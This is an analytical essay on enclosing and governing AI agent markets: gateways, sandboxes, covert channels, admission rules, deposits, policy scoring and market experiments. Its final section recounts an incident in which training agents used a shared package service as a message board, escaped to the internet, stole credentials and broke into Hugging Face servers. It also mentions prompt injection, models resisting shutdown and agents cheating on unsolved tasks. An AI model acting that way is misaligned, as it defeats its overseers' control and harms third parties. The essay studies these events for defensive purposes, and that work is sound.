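Incoming traffic also needs a gateway, because a trustworthy tool can return deceptive text. Anthropic's programming and office agents pass tool calls through proxies, which can use a small, fast model to inspect the results before the main model reads them. This adds delay and misses some attacks, though the main model resists many of those. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, hidden instructions succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in around 5–6% of cases when the attacker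 could adapt over 100 attempts. A market that lets an unknown seller send unlimited messages would allow that many attempts, so the gateway should limit how often each seller can send messages.

### Insulation and separate compartments

An operator can avoid much of this inspection by controlling the form in which information arrives, as with the vetted interfaces that Tomašev and colleagues propose instead of web access. These interfaces are part of a principle called insulation, which covers agents' network connections and the data and resources they can use.

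Such an interface can return today's price for a box of gloves in a field that holds only a number, so the field can't carry instructions that a web page might contain. The number may still be false, and the operator has to build and maintain an interface for each source. The agent also can't use any source that the operator didn't anticipate. The approach therefore suits a market in gloves far better than research, where the useful page is often one that nobody expected.

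Insulation also includes the human checks on outputs. Tomašev and colleagues want barriers inside the sandbox too, with each agent working in its own smaller sandbox and dealing with the rest of the market only after passing local safety checks. They also suggest dividing the market into compartments, which makes it harder to combine abilities that are much more dangerous together, such as running code and holding data. But the division delays every exchange between compartments, including the harmless ones.

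Separation fails if agents in different compartments read the same material. Tomašev and colleagues warn of "agent traps", malicious text that an attacker plants in a shared database or web page for agents to find, and they recommend cleaning such material before any agent reads it. Anthropic nearly created such a trap by accident when, after the credential exercise, staff posted the malicious prompt in the company's internal chat to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's agents read the chat, and staff added a marker to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

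A separate agent can also improve safety by reading untrusted text and passing only structured facts to other agents. But the main agent may trust this report more than the original page because another agent wrote it. An attacker who deceives the reading agent then gains more influence than the page alone would have given them. To limit what a deceived agent can do, CoSAI recommends that an agent delegating work grant at most its own authority, and preferably only what the task needs.

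### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic combines these layers differently in its three products, mainly because their users differ in how well they can supervise an agent.

| | Temporary container (claude.ai) | Sandbox with human approval (Claude Code) | Local virtual machine (Claude Cowork) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent's code runs | Anthropic's servers | The user's computer | A virtual machine on the user's computer |
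| What the agent can damage | A container that lasts one session | The user's working folder | The folders that the user shares |
| What the user has to judge | Nothing | Computer commands | Which folders to share |
| Main cost | No lasting workspace and no access to the user's computer | Interruptions | Slow start and poor visibility for security staff |

The temporary container is the safest option for the user and the most limited. The agent has no access to the user's files and starts each session with an empty workspace, so Anthropic's main concerns are protecting its servers and isolating customers from one another.

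Claude Code has to work on the user's computer, because a programming agent is of little use without access to the user's files and tools. At first it could read files freely but needed approval before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests. Anthropic reports that people paid less attention to each request as the number of requests grew, and that this became apparent within weeks.

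At a 93% approval rate, users approved about thirteen requests for every one they refused, and few people stay alert under those conditions. The rate alone does not show that they were careless, because perfectly careful users would approve the same share if 93% of the requests were harmless. Experienced users approved requests automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have stopped checking every step and started watching for signs that the agent was going wrong. Anthropic doubts that this will work as well when one person supervises many agents or when an agent writes long, complicated commands.

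Anthropic then put Claude Code in a sandbox that let it write inside the working folder but blocked the network by default. The agent no longer had to ask permission for most actions inside the sandbox, so permission requests fell by 84%. Many of the remaining requests would concern actions that crossed the boundary, where a person's judgment matters most. The sandbox also limited the damage when people checked requests badly.

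For the remaining decisions, Anthropic offers an automatic check in which a model approves or blocks commands. It catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, those in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If an agent issued 10,000 commands and 20 were overeager, the check would stop about 17 of those and let three through, and it would also block around 40 harmless commands. Letting three through may be tolerable if the worst command can only damage a folder that has a backup, but not if it can empty a bank account. Anthropic describes the check as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

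These figures are a reason not to rely heavily on the human checks in Tomašev and colleagues' design. Most of Claude Code's users are programmers who can read the commands in front of them, and their attention still lapsed. A market's reviewers would often know less about what they were approving. Such a market should probably handle as many outputs as possible with fixed rules and keep human review for the few that are both unusual and hard to reverse.

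Cowork's users mostly can't read computer commands, so Anthropic didn't want safety to depend on their approval. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside could grant it an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the agent failed too and couldn't help the user fix the problem. Anthropic then moved the part of the agent that sends requests to the model and plans the next step out of the virtual machine, while the code that the agent writes still runs inside. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still restricts what that code can reach. It also moved locally installed tools outside, where they run like any other software on the computer. The user or the company's administrator now has to decide which of those tools to trust.

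### How isolation blinds the defender

Many companies install security software on every computer to watch running programs and raise an alarm when one behaves suspiciously. When such companies looked at Cowork, their security teams asked why this software couldn't see what the agent was doing. The virtual machine that contained the agent also kept the security software out. From outside, the virtual machine appeared as a single process with unreadable contents.

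Anthropic partly addresses this by letting administrators collect logs from the virtual machine afterwards, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring. A log also looks normal when a trusted agent does the damage, as with the hypothetical procurement agent.

An operator can put monitoring software inside the virtual machine, but an agent that takes over the machine may be able to tamper with it. Monitoring at the gateways is out of the agent's reach but covers only what crosses them. Doing both is better, and a difference between the two records would be a warning. CoSAI recommends that the boundary also report each attempt it blocks, somewhere the agent can't edit the report, because otherwise the operator gets no warning that an agent is testing the boundary.

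### The confinement problem

All of these layers guard channels that somebody has identified. Butler Lampson, a computer scientist then at Xerox, showed in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) how many of them people are likely to miss. He imagined a customer who gives private data to a program that someone else wrote. The customer wants the program to do its work without passing the data to the program's owner or anyone else.

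Some of the leaks are obvious, such as a program that writes the data to a file for its owner to collect later. Others use legitimate channels. The owner has to receive a bill for the program's services, and the program could encode the data in the amount. The hardest to stop are what Lampson named covert channels, which nobody designed to carry information. A program could vary how heavily it uses the computer, and another program on the same machine could measure the changes and decode them.

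Lampson's simplest remedy was to bar the confined program from calling any other, which is secure but seldom practical. If it does call other programs, each must be either trustworthy or confined in the same way. The customer must also be able to decide what goes into every channel that stays open, a rule Lampson called masking.

The glove market has the same problem, with the dental practice as the customer and the agent as the program. If the order form accepts any quantity from 1 to 50, each order can carry log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits of information, to a seller who knows the code. A 16-digit number contains about 53 bits, so ten orders would be enough to reveal it. Fixing the quantity at 40 in advance, as masking requires, prevents it from carrying any information, although the timing of the orders could still carry a little. If the practice needs to vary the quantity, the operator can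 allow only multiples of ten. Each order then carries log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, so revealing the same number takes 23 orders, or nearly two years at one order a month.

Operators can therefore focus on slowing covert channels. They can rarely stop the flow of information entirely while keeping the agent useful, but they can make it so slow that a secret is worthless by the time it gets out. This works for large secrets, such as a customer database, but badly for small ones. For example, whether the practice will pay more than $300 is a single bit, which one order is enough to reveal.

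### What the undecidability argument implies

A more basic objection to enclosure comes from the theory of computation. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will harm people. The proof is short and works by contradiction.

No procedure can determine, for every program P and input x, whether running P on x would cause harm. Suppose a procedure, Harm(P, x), always finished with the correct answer. For any program T and input y, let Q be a program that first runs T on y, somewhere T can do no damage, and then does something harmful. Q causes harm exactly when T stops on y, because if T runs forever, Q never reaches the harmful step. Applying Harm to Q would therefore reveal whether T stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer that question, the halting problem,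 for every program and input, so Harm cannot exist.

The proof is sound, but it rules out less than the title suggests. It applies only to procedures that give the right answer for every possible program. A more cautious procedure could still approve the programs it can show to be safe and refuse the rest, although it would reject many harmless ones. The theorem also does not prevent someone from proving that a particular program is safe.

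A boundary avoids the problem in a different way, by not predicting what an agent will do. When an agent submits an order form, the gateway checks only whether each field obeys a fixed rule, such as the limit on quantity. Each check takes a fraction of a second and always finishes, whatever the agent's reasons for the order. The operator can also stop every agent after an hour, so none can run forever. Tomašev and colleagues caution that strict containment of a single agent may not be fully achievable, citing Alfonseca and colleagues. That caution is reasonable, but software flaws and forgotten channels are better reasons for it than the theorem.

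The difficulty returns when the gateway has to judge the meaning of what it lets through. Suppose the agents write software that customers run outside the environment. The gateway can easily check a file's size and format, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it will cause harm. The operator then has to accept only simple kinds of program that it can verify, refuse many useful ones, or let some through on trust. The same is roughly true of persuasive text, whose effects depend on who reads it. Access limits therefore work best for narrow outputs, such as orders for gloves, and worst for programs and arguments.

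Someone also has to decide which channels are safe enough to open, and no theorem helps with that. But the judgment is about a form or a type of message, so an operator can make it once, in advance, rather than for each agent that might use the channel.

### How boundaries hold against current models

The boundary is software, and models are quickly getting better at attacking software. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small company network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a task that the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in December two OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without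 human help or any entry route planted by the designers. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

The conditions favored the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The news site Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error had given the model a head start. The fastest run cost about $50 in computing and took 5 hours and 18 minutes, which would have given an alert security team some time to respond. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nonetheless said that organizations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

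Succeeding in one simulated network doesn't mean these models can hack every system. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges built on real systems and left 140 unsolved. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

The operator of an enclosed environment can improve on the simulated network on some of these points by employing people to watch and refusing agents that lack safeguards. But it may find the safeguards hard to check, since anyone can remove them from a model whose weights are public. Setup errors also happen outside tests. CoSAI looked at serious incidents from the summer of 2026 and found that in most of them the agent had used network access that somebody had given it, on purpose or by mistake, rather than breaking out of a sandbox.

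Adding layers of defense helps less against a skilled attacker than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. If three layers each stop nine escapes out of ten and fail independently, only one attempt in a thousand gets through all three. But an agent that is good at finding new software flaws may defeat all three with the same skill, and in the worst case one attempt in ten still gets through. Tomašev and colleagues argue for layered defenses on the condition that the layers mostly fail for different reasons. The layers should therefore differ in kind. For example, an agent may be able to escape two nested virtual machines with the same skill, but if credentials are kept out of both, it has none to steal there.

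A simple test would also catch many of the mistakes that CoSAI describes. CoSAI recommends that before any agent starts, a program inside the sandbox should try actions the policy forbids, such as connecting to the internet or opening a file outside the permitted folder. If any attempt succeeds, the agent doesn't run.

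## Admitting agents and setting the rules they work under

Fraud can still be widespread in a market with a sound boundary, so the operator also has to decide whose agents to admit and what they may do to one another. Tomašev and colleagues set out a detailed scheme for this in *Distributional AGI Safety*. For example, a small wholesaler might want to send a sales agent into the glove market.

### One agent's way in

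The agent first needs an identifier that nobody can forge. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a pair of cryptographic keys. The wholesaler keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign the agent's messages. The operator lists the public key in a central directory so that anyone can check a signature. Another seller can copy the agent's name but can't forge its signature. Anyone who stole the private key could still impersonate the agent, so the key belongs outside the sandbox with the other credentials.

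The operator then links the identifier to a person or company, because a cheated buyer can't sue software. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* compares this link to a license plate, which connects a car to its driver. The link also makes it harder for one person to pose as many people (a Sybil attack). In one case the paper cites, someone defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it through multiple fake accounts.

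The owner's name doesn't have to be public. Buyers might see only that a verified company is responsible for the agent, while a trusted intermediary holds the name and releases it in a dispute. Whoever holds the names has to protect them from theft. Some activities, such as whistleblowing, depend on anonymity. Keeping names private matters little to glove sellers, who want buyers to know who they are, but it would matter in a market where people's agents sought medical advice.

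An agent would next need a safety certificate. Tomašev and colleagues want each agent to meet a minimum standard of resistance to hostile inputs, with new tests from time to time. A certificate could also state which tools the agent can use, how closely people supervise it, or whether it deletes sensitive information after a task. No tester can currently establish that an agent will never cheat, though buyers would value that assurance most.

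The operator should repeat some of an agent certifier's tests itself, because certification can be unreliable. TRUSTe, a company that gave websites a seal for their privacy policies, often didn't check the policies at all. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites evidence from Edelman (2009) that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. This makes some sense, since a seal given without checks is most useful to sites that would fail them.

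The operator also has to check that an agent seeking entry is the one it approved. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose storing a hash, a short code computed from the agent's definition that changes if anyone alters the agent's instructions or tools. The operator recomputes the hash before each task, and an agent whose hash has changed has to register again. This won't catch every change, because an agent with the same definition may still behave differently depending on what it has stored in its memory.

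The agent then registers a role, which sets its permissions. A seller can answer requests for quotes and read orders addressed to it, but can't see rivals' quotes or release payments. Tomašev and colleagues would also reserve high-stakes actions for agents with suitable security certificates.

Finally, before taking on important work, the agent has to put down a deposit. If an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently, the money goes to the injured party or an insurance pool. To deter fraud, the expected loss has to exceed the gain. Suppose the wholesaler could make an extra $2,000 by shipping defective gloves. If half of such frauds are caught, the deposit must be more than $4,000. If only one in ten is caught, it must be more than $20,000, which a small honest wholesaler may not be able to set aside. An operator that rarely catches fraud therefore can't rely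 on larger deposits to deter it unless it is willing to shut out small sellers.

### Copies, splits and mergers

These conditions depend on the operator being able to tell one agent from another. But the wholesaler's agent could start nine copies of itself in seconds, and each could present the same key, certificate and record.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes sub-agents, which do part of a task and often disappear afterwards, from copies that persist and do work of their own. A corporation has to register a new subsidiary, which has its own directors. An agent can copy itself without registering the copy, yet the person responsible for the original has to answer for it and all its copies. Tomašev and colleagues would also link the owner to every agent that an admitted agent helps to create. An operator could enforce this by refusing to run a copy until the directory lists it.

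Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, use "thin" identity to mean knowing who is responsible for an agent. They argue that this isn't enough, because even a careful owner can't foresee or supervise everything an agent does. In their view, the law will sometimes need to influence the agent itself, with penalties that hinder its goals. That requires "thick" identity, which means sorting AI systems into lasting units that each pursue a coherent set of goals.

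They illustrate the difficulty with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Suppose Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't restrain Betty. If instead each twin is happy as long as either of them succeeds, punishing only one restrains neither, so a court would have to punish both.

The wholesaler's ten copies could resemble the twins in either case. If each copy cares only about its own orders, the operator has to find the one that cheated. If all ten want the wholesaler to sell more gloves, expelling one achieves little, because the other nine carry on. An outside observer would find it hard to tell which is true, since two copies can behave alike while pursuing different goals. Models may also differ in how much they care about their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted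 being shut down did so more often when warned in their instructions that no other copy existed.

Copying also complicates reputation. If every copy inherits the original agent's reputation, a fraudster can build one honest record and then cheat with a hundred copies at once, but if no copy does, an honest seller has to build a new reputation for each copy it adds. Similarly, a $4,000 deposit may deter one $2,000 fraud, but it won't deter ten copies that commit one each. The simplest remedy is probably to give each owner a single record and a single deposit, and to limit the total value of open orders across all the owner's copies. Telescript's designers did something similar in the 1990s when they made each agent share its allowance with any agents it created.

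Merging two agents can expose confidential information. Suppose one of the wholesaler's agents has seen a hospital's confidential budget and another is bidding for the hospital's order. If they combine their memories, the bidder knows the budget. The merged agent should therefore keep every restriction that applied to either. For delegation, Kaptein and colleagues similarly recommend that an agent that receives another's work should at least take on the restrictions attached to the data behind it.

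Arbel and colleagues would avoid counting agents. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which has disclosed human owners and is run by AI systems. It could own property, make contracts and be sued, and it could act only by presenting a secure digital certificate. Its AI managers would have good reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals, because others might waste its money and computing power. Badly organized A-corps would eventually run out of both, and those that remained would behave like coherent agents.

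This would suit the glove market, which could admit the wholesaler's A-corp as a single member no matter how many copies worked inside it. But the process depends on badly run A-corps failing, and they could harm customers first. An A-corp with few assets also has little to lose, so the operator would still need a deposit.

### Preventing a breach or punishing it

Once an agent is inside, the operator can enforce a rule by making it impossible to break, which researchers call regimentation, or by penalizing agents that break it.

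The computer scientists Pablo Noriega, Carles Sierra and Marc Esteva helped develop "electronic institutions", which turn an organization's rules into software. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes such an institution as a machine-readable list of roles and norms, plus software that admits agents and applies sanctions. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018) discusses ISLANDER, a tool for designing electronic institutions whose norms agents cannot violate. Designers can also use it to check that agents will follow the institution's definition and that the system won't get stuck.

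In the glove market, an electronic institution might allow only one sequence of events: the buyer requests a quote, the seller gives one, the buyer accepts, and the payment goes through. A seller can't charge a buyer who hasn't accepted, because the software doesn't allow it. A designer could still make a mistake, such as requiring the buyer's payment details before the seller can give a quote, and the quote before the buyer can give those details. Checking the design in advance would show that no sale could take place.

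*Governing Governance* (2017) identifies two drawbacks of regimentation. It works only where somebody can build a hard constraint, and it leaves no room for exceptions, such as a driver who needs to break the speed limit in an emergency. Even a hard constraint may not control the outcome that matters. A building's software can refuse a command to heat a room above 22°C, but sunlight can still warm the room past that temperature. Similarly, gloves may tear even if the glove market withholds payment until they arrive.

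Punishment can deal with these cases, but it usually needs a series of rules, each enforcing the one before it. In an example from *Governing Governance*, a passenger should buy a ticket before boarding a train. A guard fines a passenger who hasn't, and removes one who refuses to pay. The glove market could fine a seller for late delivery, take the fine from the seller's deposit if it isn't paid, and expel the seller if the deposit runs out. These penalties work only if the seller has a deposit and a lasting identity.

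An operator should generally prevent breaches that software can recognize and nobody can undo, such as a payment to an account outside the market. Punishment suits rules that take judgment to apply, such as a ban on exaggerating a product's quality.

### Rules about sequences

Some breaches consist entirely of permitted steps. Suppose the wholesaler's agent may read customers' delivery records to answer questions about late orders, and may also email the courier. It summarizes the week's problems from a dental practice's record and sends the summary to the courier. Each step is allowed, but the courier now has the practice's order history, which the practice never agreed to share.

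Ordinary access control can't catch this, because it considers only who is acting and what kind of action they want to take. Kaptein and colleagues propose policies that also consider what has already happened. Before an agent acts, each policy j calculates a score

π_j(A, P, s*, Σ)

between 0 and 1, for the probability that the action would break the policy. A is the agent, P is the path of steps it has taken so far, s* is the step it proposes, and Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the agents.

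One of their policies deals with leaks. The operator rates how sensitive each kind of data is, here on an invented scale from 0 to 10. When an agent tries to send something outside, its score is the highest rating among the data it has read, divided by 10.

| Proposed step | Allowed on its own? | Highest rating after the step | Score for leaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the glove catalog | Yes | 1 | 0 |
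| Open the delivery record | Yes | 8 | 0 |
| Write a summary | Yes | 8 | 0 |
| Email the courier | Yes | 8 | 0.8 |

If the agent had emailed the courier right after reading the catalog, the score would have been only 0.1. The operator can allow actions with low scores, hold those with middling scores for a person to review, and block those with high scores. It doesn't need to reread the agent's whole history each time, because the highest rating so far is enough for this policy.

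The shared record matters when a breach involves several agents. Kaptein and colleagues describe a financial firm that must keep its advisers' information about pending deals away from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent, whose answer may contain related information. Neither agent has broken a rule on its own, so the operator must check both histories to notice the problem.

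When several policies apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores into the probability that the action breaks at least one:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ).

If ten policies each assign an action a risk of 0.1, the combined risk is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, so an operator could block an action even though no single policy gave it a high score. The formula also treats the risks as independent. If all ten scores are based on the same fact, the true probability may be close to 0.1. Kaptein and colleagues advise running new policies for a while without enforcing them, to see how much legitimate work they would stop.

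The paper presents no experimental results. Kyvvu, a company where Kaptein and Khan work, has built a version of the system, but its scores measure how serious a concern is and are not yet reliable probabilities. An agent that writes and runs a program may hide many actions inside what looks like one step. An agent that learned how the scores work could plan a harmful path whose steps all score low.

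The framework covers only agents within one organization, which is its biggest limitation for a shared market. The glove market's operator can see what the wholesaler's agent reads inside the market, but not what it has read at the wholesaler's office. The operator could ask sellers to label sensitive data before it enters, but would have to trust their labels.

### Rules that work through prices

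Tomašev and colleagues also want the market to make good behavior profitable, which it may not do now. If safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, a seller that skips them can charge less, and buyers who can't see the difference will choose the cheaper agent. Careful sellers then have to drop their checks or lose business. Tomašev and colleagues hope that buyers will pay more for certified agents, but acknowledge that it isn't always possible to estimate the risks of a complex task in advance. TRUSTe's record also suggests that careless sellers may be especially eager to get certified.

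They also propose a Pigouvian tax, which is a fee on harmful side effects. In their example, a shared database fills up with repetitive entries, making searches slower and less accurate for everyone. They would charge each agent according to how closely its new entry resembles verified entries already there.

Suppose the glove market keeps a database of glove tests, and a completely redundant entry costs the other agents a total of 20 cents in extra searching (the numbers here are invented). The operator sets the fee at 20 cents times the share of the entry that is redundant. The wholesaler's agent wants to post 1,000 summaries of its own advertising, each 95% redundant, because each brings in 5 cents of extra business.

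| | Wholesaler's gain | Fee | Cost to other agents | Will it post? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the fee | $50 | $0 | $190 | Yes |
| With the fee | $50 | $190 | $190 if it posts | No |

A laboratory that posts 20 new test reports, each only 10% redundant, pays 40 cents for all of them.

The fee penalizes repetition even when it is useful. If a second laboratory confirms that a brand of glove tears easily, its report might be 95% redundant and cost 19 cents to post, although buyers would value the confirmation far more than most new entries. Tomašev and colleagues accept that redundancy is sometimes desirable and that each kind of problem would need its own way to estimate the value of information. A false report could also be cheap to post because nothing in the database resembles it. The operator therefore also has to check that entries are true, which is much harder than measuring similarity.

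Small charges on every interaction are meant to discourage spam and endless haggling. At a tenth of a cent per message, a purchase that takes 30 messages costs 3 cents, while a million unwanted messages cost $1,000. But the charge does little to deter a targeted attack. At the success rate in Gray Swan's test, 100 messages would give an attacker about a 5% chance of stealing a $300 order. That chance is worth about $15, but the messages would cost only 10 cents. To make the attack unprofitable, the operator would have to charge more than 15 cents a message, which would add $4.50 to an ordinary purchase. A limit on messages from unknown sellers is a better defense.

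Reputation gives sellers a reason to behave well after they have been admitted. When an agent breaks trust, Tomašev and colleagues want the market to quickly revoke its credentials, freeze its deposit and mark its past transactions for review. If these steps are automatic, a rival could use false complaints to trigger them against an honest seller. A seller might also build a good record by trading with its own copies, so the operator should look for groups of agents that circulate money among themselves.

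Price-fixing is harder to detect, because agents can collude without communicating. Suppose two sellers each pay $5 for a box of gloves and charge $8, and they share 100 orders a day equally, so each makes $150 a day. If one cuts its price to $7.50, it wins all 100 orders and makes $250 that day. But if the other matches the cut the next day, each makes only $125 a day from then on, and after four days at that rate the first seller has lost the extra $100 it gained. Pricing agents that have learned this will leave the price at $8, and buyers will pay more than they would in a competitive market. Agents that can match a price within seconds have even less reason to cut it.

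The operator can search for suspicious patterns, but it won't find any messages in which the sellers agreed on a price. The seller's role already hides rivals' quotes, which makes it harder to match a price cut, but a seller that suddenly loses its orders can still guess that a rival has undercut it.

Tomašev and colleagues would also use smart contracts, programs that release payment only when the work meets agreed conditions. For 40 boxes of gloves, a courier's delivery scan may be enough to release payment. But if a buyer orders a report on which gloves suit people with allergies, ordinary software can't assess its quality. An AI judge would read the report and the contract, then pass or fail the report.

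The seller could try to manipulate the judge, for example by hiding instructions in the report. Tomašev and colleagues recommend using judges that come from independent bodies and undergo strict performance tests. Limiting how often a seller can resubmit its work would also help, because each attempt is another chance to deceive the judge.

The overseer that rules on deposits could also make costly mistakes. If it wrongly condemns 1% of honest work, an honest seller with a $4,000 deposit would lose $40 per task on average. A wholesaler that makes $50 on each task would be left with $10 and have little reason to stay. Kaptein and colleagues require policies to give the same result for the same facts, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision. An AI judge may not meet this standard, and a seller that loses its deposit should probably be able to appeal to a person.

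### Experiments with agent markets and societies

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, where customers' agents buy from businesses' agents. Joining requires only a name and a description of the service. The software allows agents only to search, send text, propose an order, pay and receive messages, but it doesn't restrict what they write.

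In a typical test, agents for 100 customers looked for restaurants or contractors among 300 businesses. The researchers valued a purchase at twice the average price of the items if the business met every one of the customer's requirements, and at nothing otherwise. A customer who paid $9 for a suitable meal with an average price of $10 would gain $11, while one who paid $9 at a restaurant without the required parking would lose $9.

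When the market offered only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this reflects the limits of these agents and their own design choices, and newer models may well do better. Still, these results weaken the objection that enclosed markets limit choice, because a buyer whose agent sees ten well-chosen sellers instead of thousands may not lose much.

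The agents also strongly favored the first offer they received, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases. Responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so in such a market the glove wholesaler would gain more from responding faster than from improving its gloves.

An operator could remove the advantage by holding all offers until a deadline and delivering them together. Bansal and colleagues didn't test this, but their results from search lists suggest that it might work. When the listed businesses were identical, the stronger models chose each about equally often. The small model Qwen3-4B, however, picked the third one 57% of the time among restaurants and 67% among contractors. The operator should therefore also shuffle the list for each buyer.

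Some businesses in the experiment tried to manipulate customers' agents with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals or text that looked like system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o and two smaller models, the fake instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. The market had no way to check awards, since businesses wrote their own descriptions. An operator could verify credentials and display them in a field that businesses can't edit, but customers' agents would still have to ignore false claims elsewhere.

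In *Emergence World*, an experiment on agent societies, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) placed agents in simulated towns for 15 days, with more than 40 locations, over 120 tools, and live news and weather. The software makes some rules impossible to break. For example, an agent can vote only at the town hall, no matter what argument it makes. The agents make other rules themselves, and a proposal that wins 70% of the vote can redistribute resources, punish an agent or delete it.

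Four simulated towns each ran on a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and a fifth ran on a mixture of models. All five began with the same roles and rules, and some developed stable government. According to *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026), Claude's town was the safest, while Grok's agents committed 180 crimes and died out within four days. Each condition had only one town, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

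The mixed town matters most for admission because agents behaved differently there than among copies of the same model. An agent certified in a test with one kind of agent may therefore behave differently in a mixed market. The operator could put newcomers on probation among the agents they will meet. A week of probation might reveal a good deal, since Akkil and colleagues saw the towns diverging within the first week.

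Voting also brings back the problem of copies. Suppose a proposal fails with support from six of ten agents (60%). If one supporter adds four copies of itself, ten of fourteen agents (71%) support the proposal, and it passes. An environment that lets agents vote should count owners rather than agents, or at least control who can create new voters.

Agents gathered on Moltbook in early 2026, but its open sign-up makes it poor evidence about how agents behave in groups. A hundred accounts might belong to a hundred owners or to one, and a person could pose as an agent. If all hundred suddenly adopt the same idea, an observer can't easily tell whether it spread among independent agents or one owner told them all to post it. In Emergence World, by contrast, the researchers know which model runs each agent and record every action.

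### Which rules have evidence behind them

The experiments cover only a small part of what researchers have proposed.

| Rule | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Limiting agents to permitted actions | Works in both simulations, but doesn't stop sellers from lying in free text |
| Letting agents vote on rules | One 15-day run for each population, with very different results |
| Judging sequences of actions | Kyvvu has built a version; Kaptein and colleagues report no results |
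| Safety certificates | Poor results from website privacy seals; Tomašev and colleagues report no trial with agents |
| Identifiers linked to owners, deposits, reputation, database fees, small charges and AI judges | Tomašev and colleagues propose them but report no trials |

Several of the rules not yet tested on agents have long been used with people. Landlords take deposits, and governments tax pollution and financial transactions. But agents, unlike people, can make a hundred copies of themselves or rewrite a complaint a thousand times in a minute, so success with people is only weak evidence that these rules will work for agents.

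Researchers could test some of these measures fairly easily, because the code for Magentic Marketplace is public. It would make sense to start with verified credentials, which address the fake awards, and simultaneous offers, which address the rush to answer first. A useful trial of deposits would let dishonest sellers create copies of themselves, and a useful trial of AI judges would let sellers try repeatedly to deceive the judges.

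## Monitoring the environment and stopping an escape

No boundary or entry test will keep every agent away from everything it shouldn't reach, so the operator also has to notice an escape quickly and end it. An agent escapes when it reaches systems or other agents that the operator meant to keep from it, even if somebody left the way open. In the summer of 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models first reached the internet 54 days before the alert that led the company to stop them. The detailed account OpenAI later published is probably the best available evidence of what monitoring has to achieve.

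### The OpenAI–Hugging Face case

OpenAI trains and tests models in sandboxes, some of which it cuts off from the internet. The agents inside still need to install software, so OpenAI gave them a package service, an internal store that could download software from the internet. Most of the agents were meant to work alone, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents used this shared service to communicate and to get out.

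The trouble began with tasks that the agents couldn't do. On May 12, an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note in the package service asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. The agents could do this without hacking because OpenAI had given them shared credentials for the service, as its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains. On May 26, partly by using information from the board, agents exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet. They later shared the method with others.

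Agents gained administrator control of the service on June 26, and on July 4 their traffic brought it down. OpenAI's security staff took it offline, blocked the route the agents had used to gain control, and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the message board. The new version came online early on July 6, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet minutes after midnight on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, and had a new message board by that afternoon.

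Most of this activity arose from ExploitGym, a test that asks an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret text, called a flag. OpenAI ran it with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure its models' full abilities. Before the incident, the models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and some of those 198 may be impossible. But they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. The agents had learned to be persistent, and when they had no honest way to finish a task, they looked for ways to cheat.

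The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. On July 10, an agent found 14 credentials belonging to the company's users exposed on the public internet and posted them to the board. Between July 11 and 13, agents used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, download four private code repositories and obtain some private data. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one system to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Most of these agents ran on an unreleased research model, but some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

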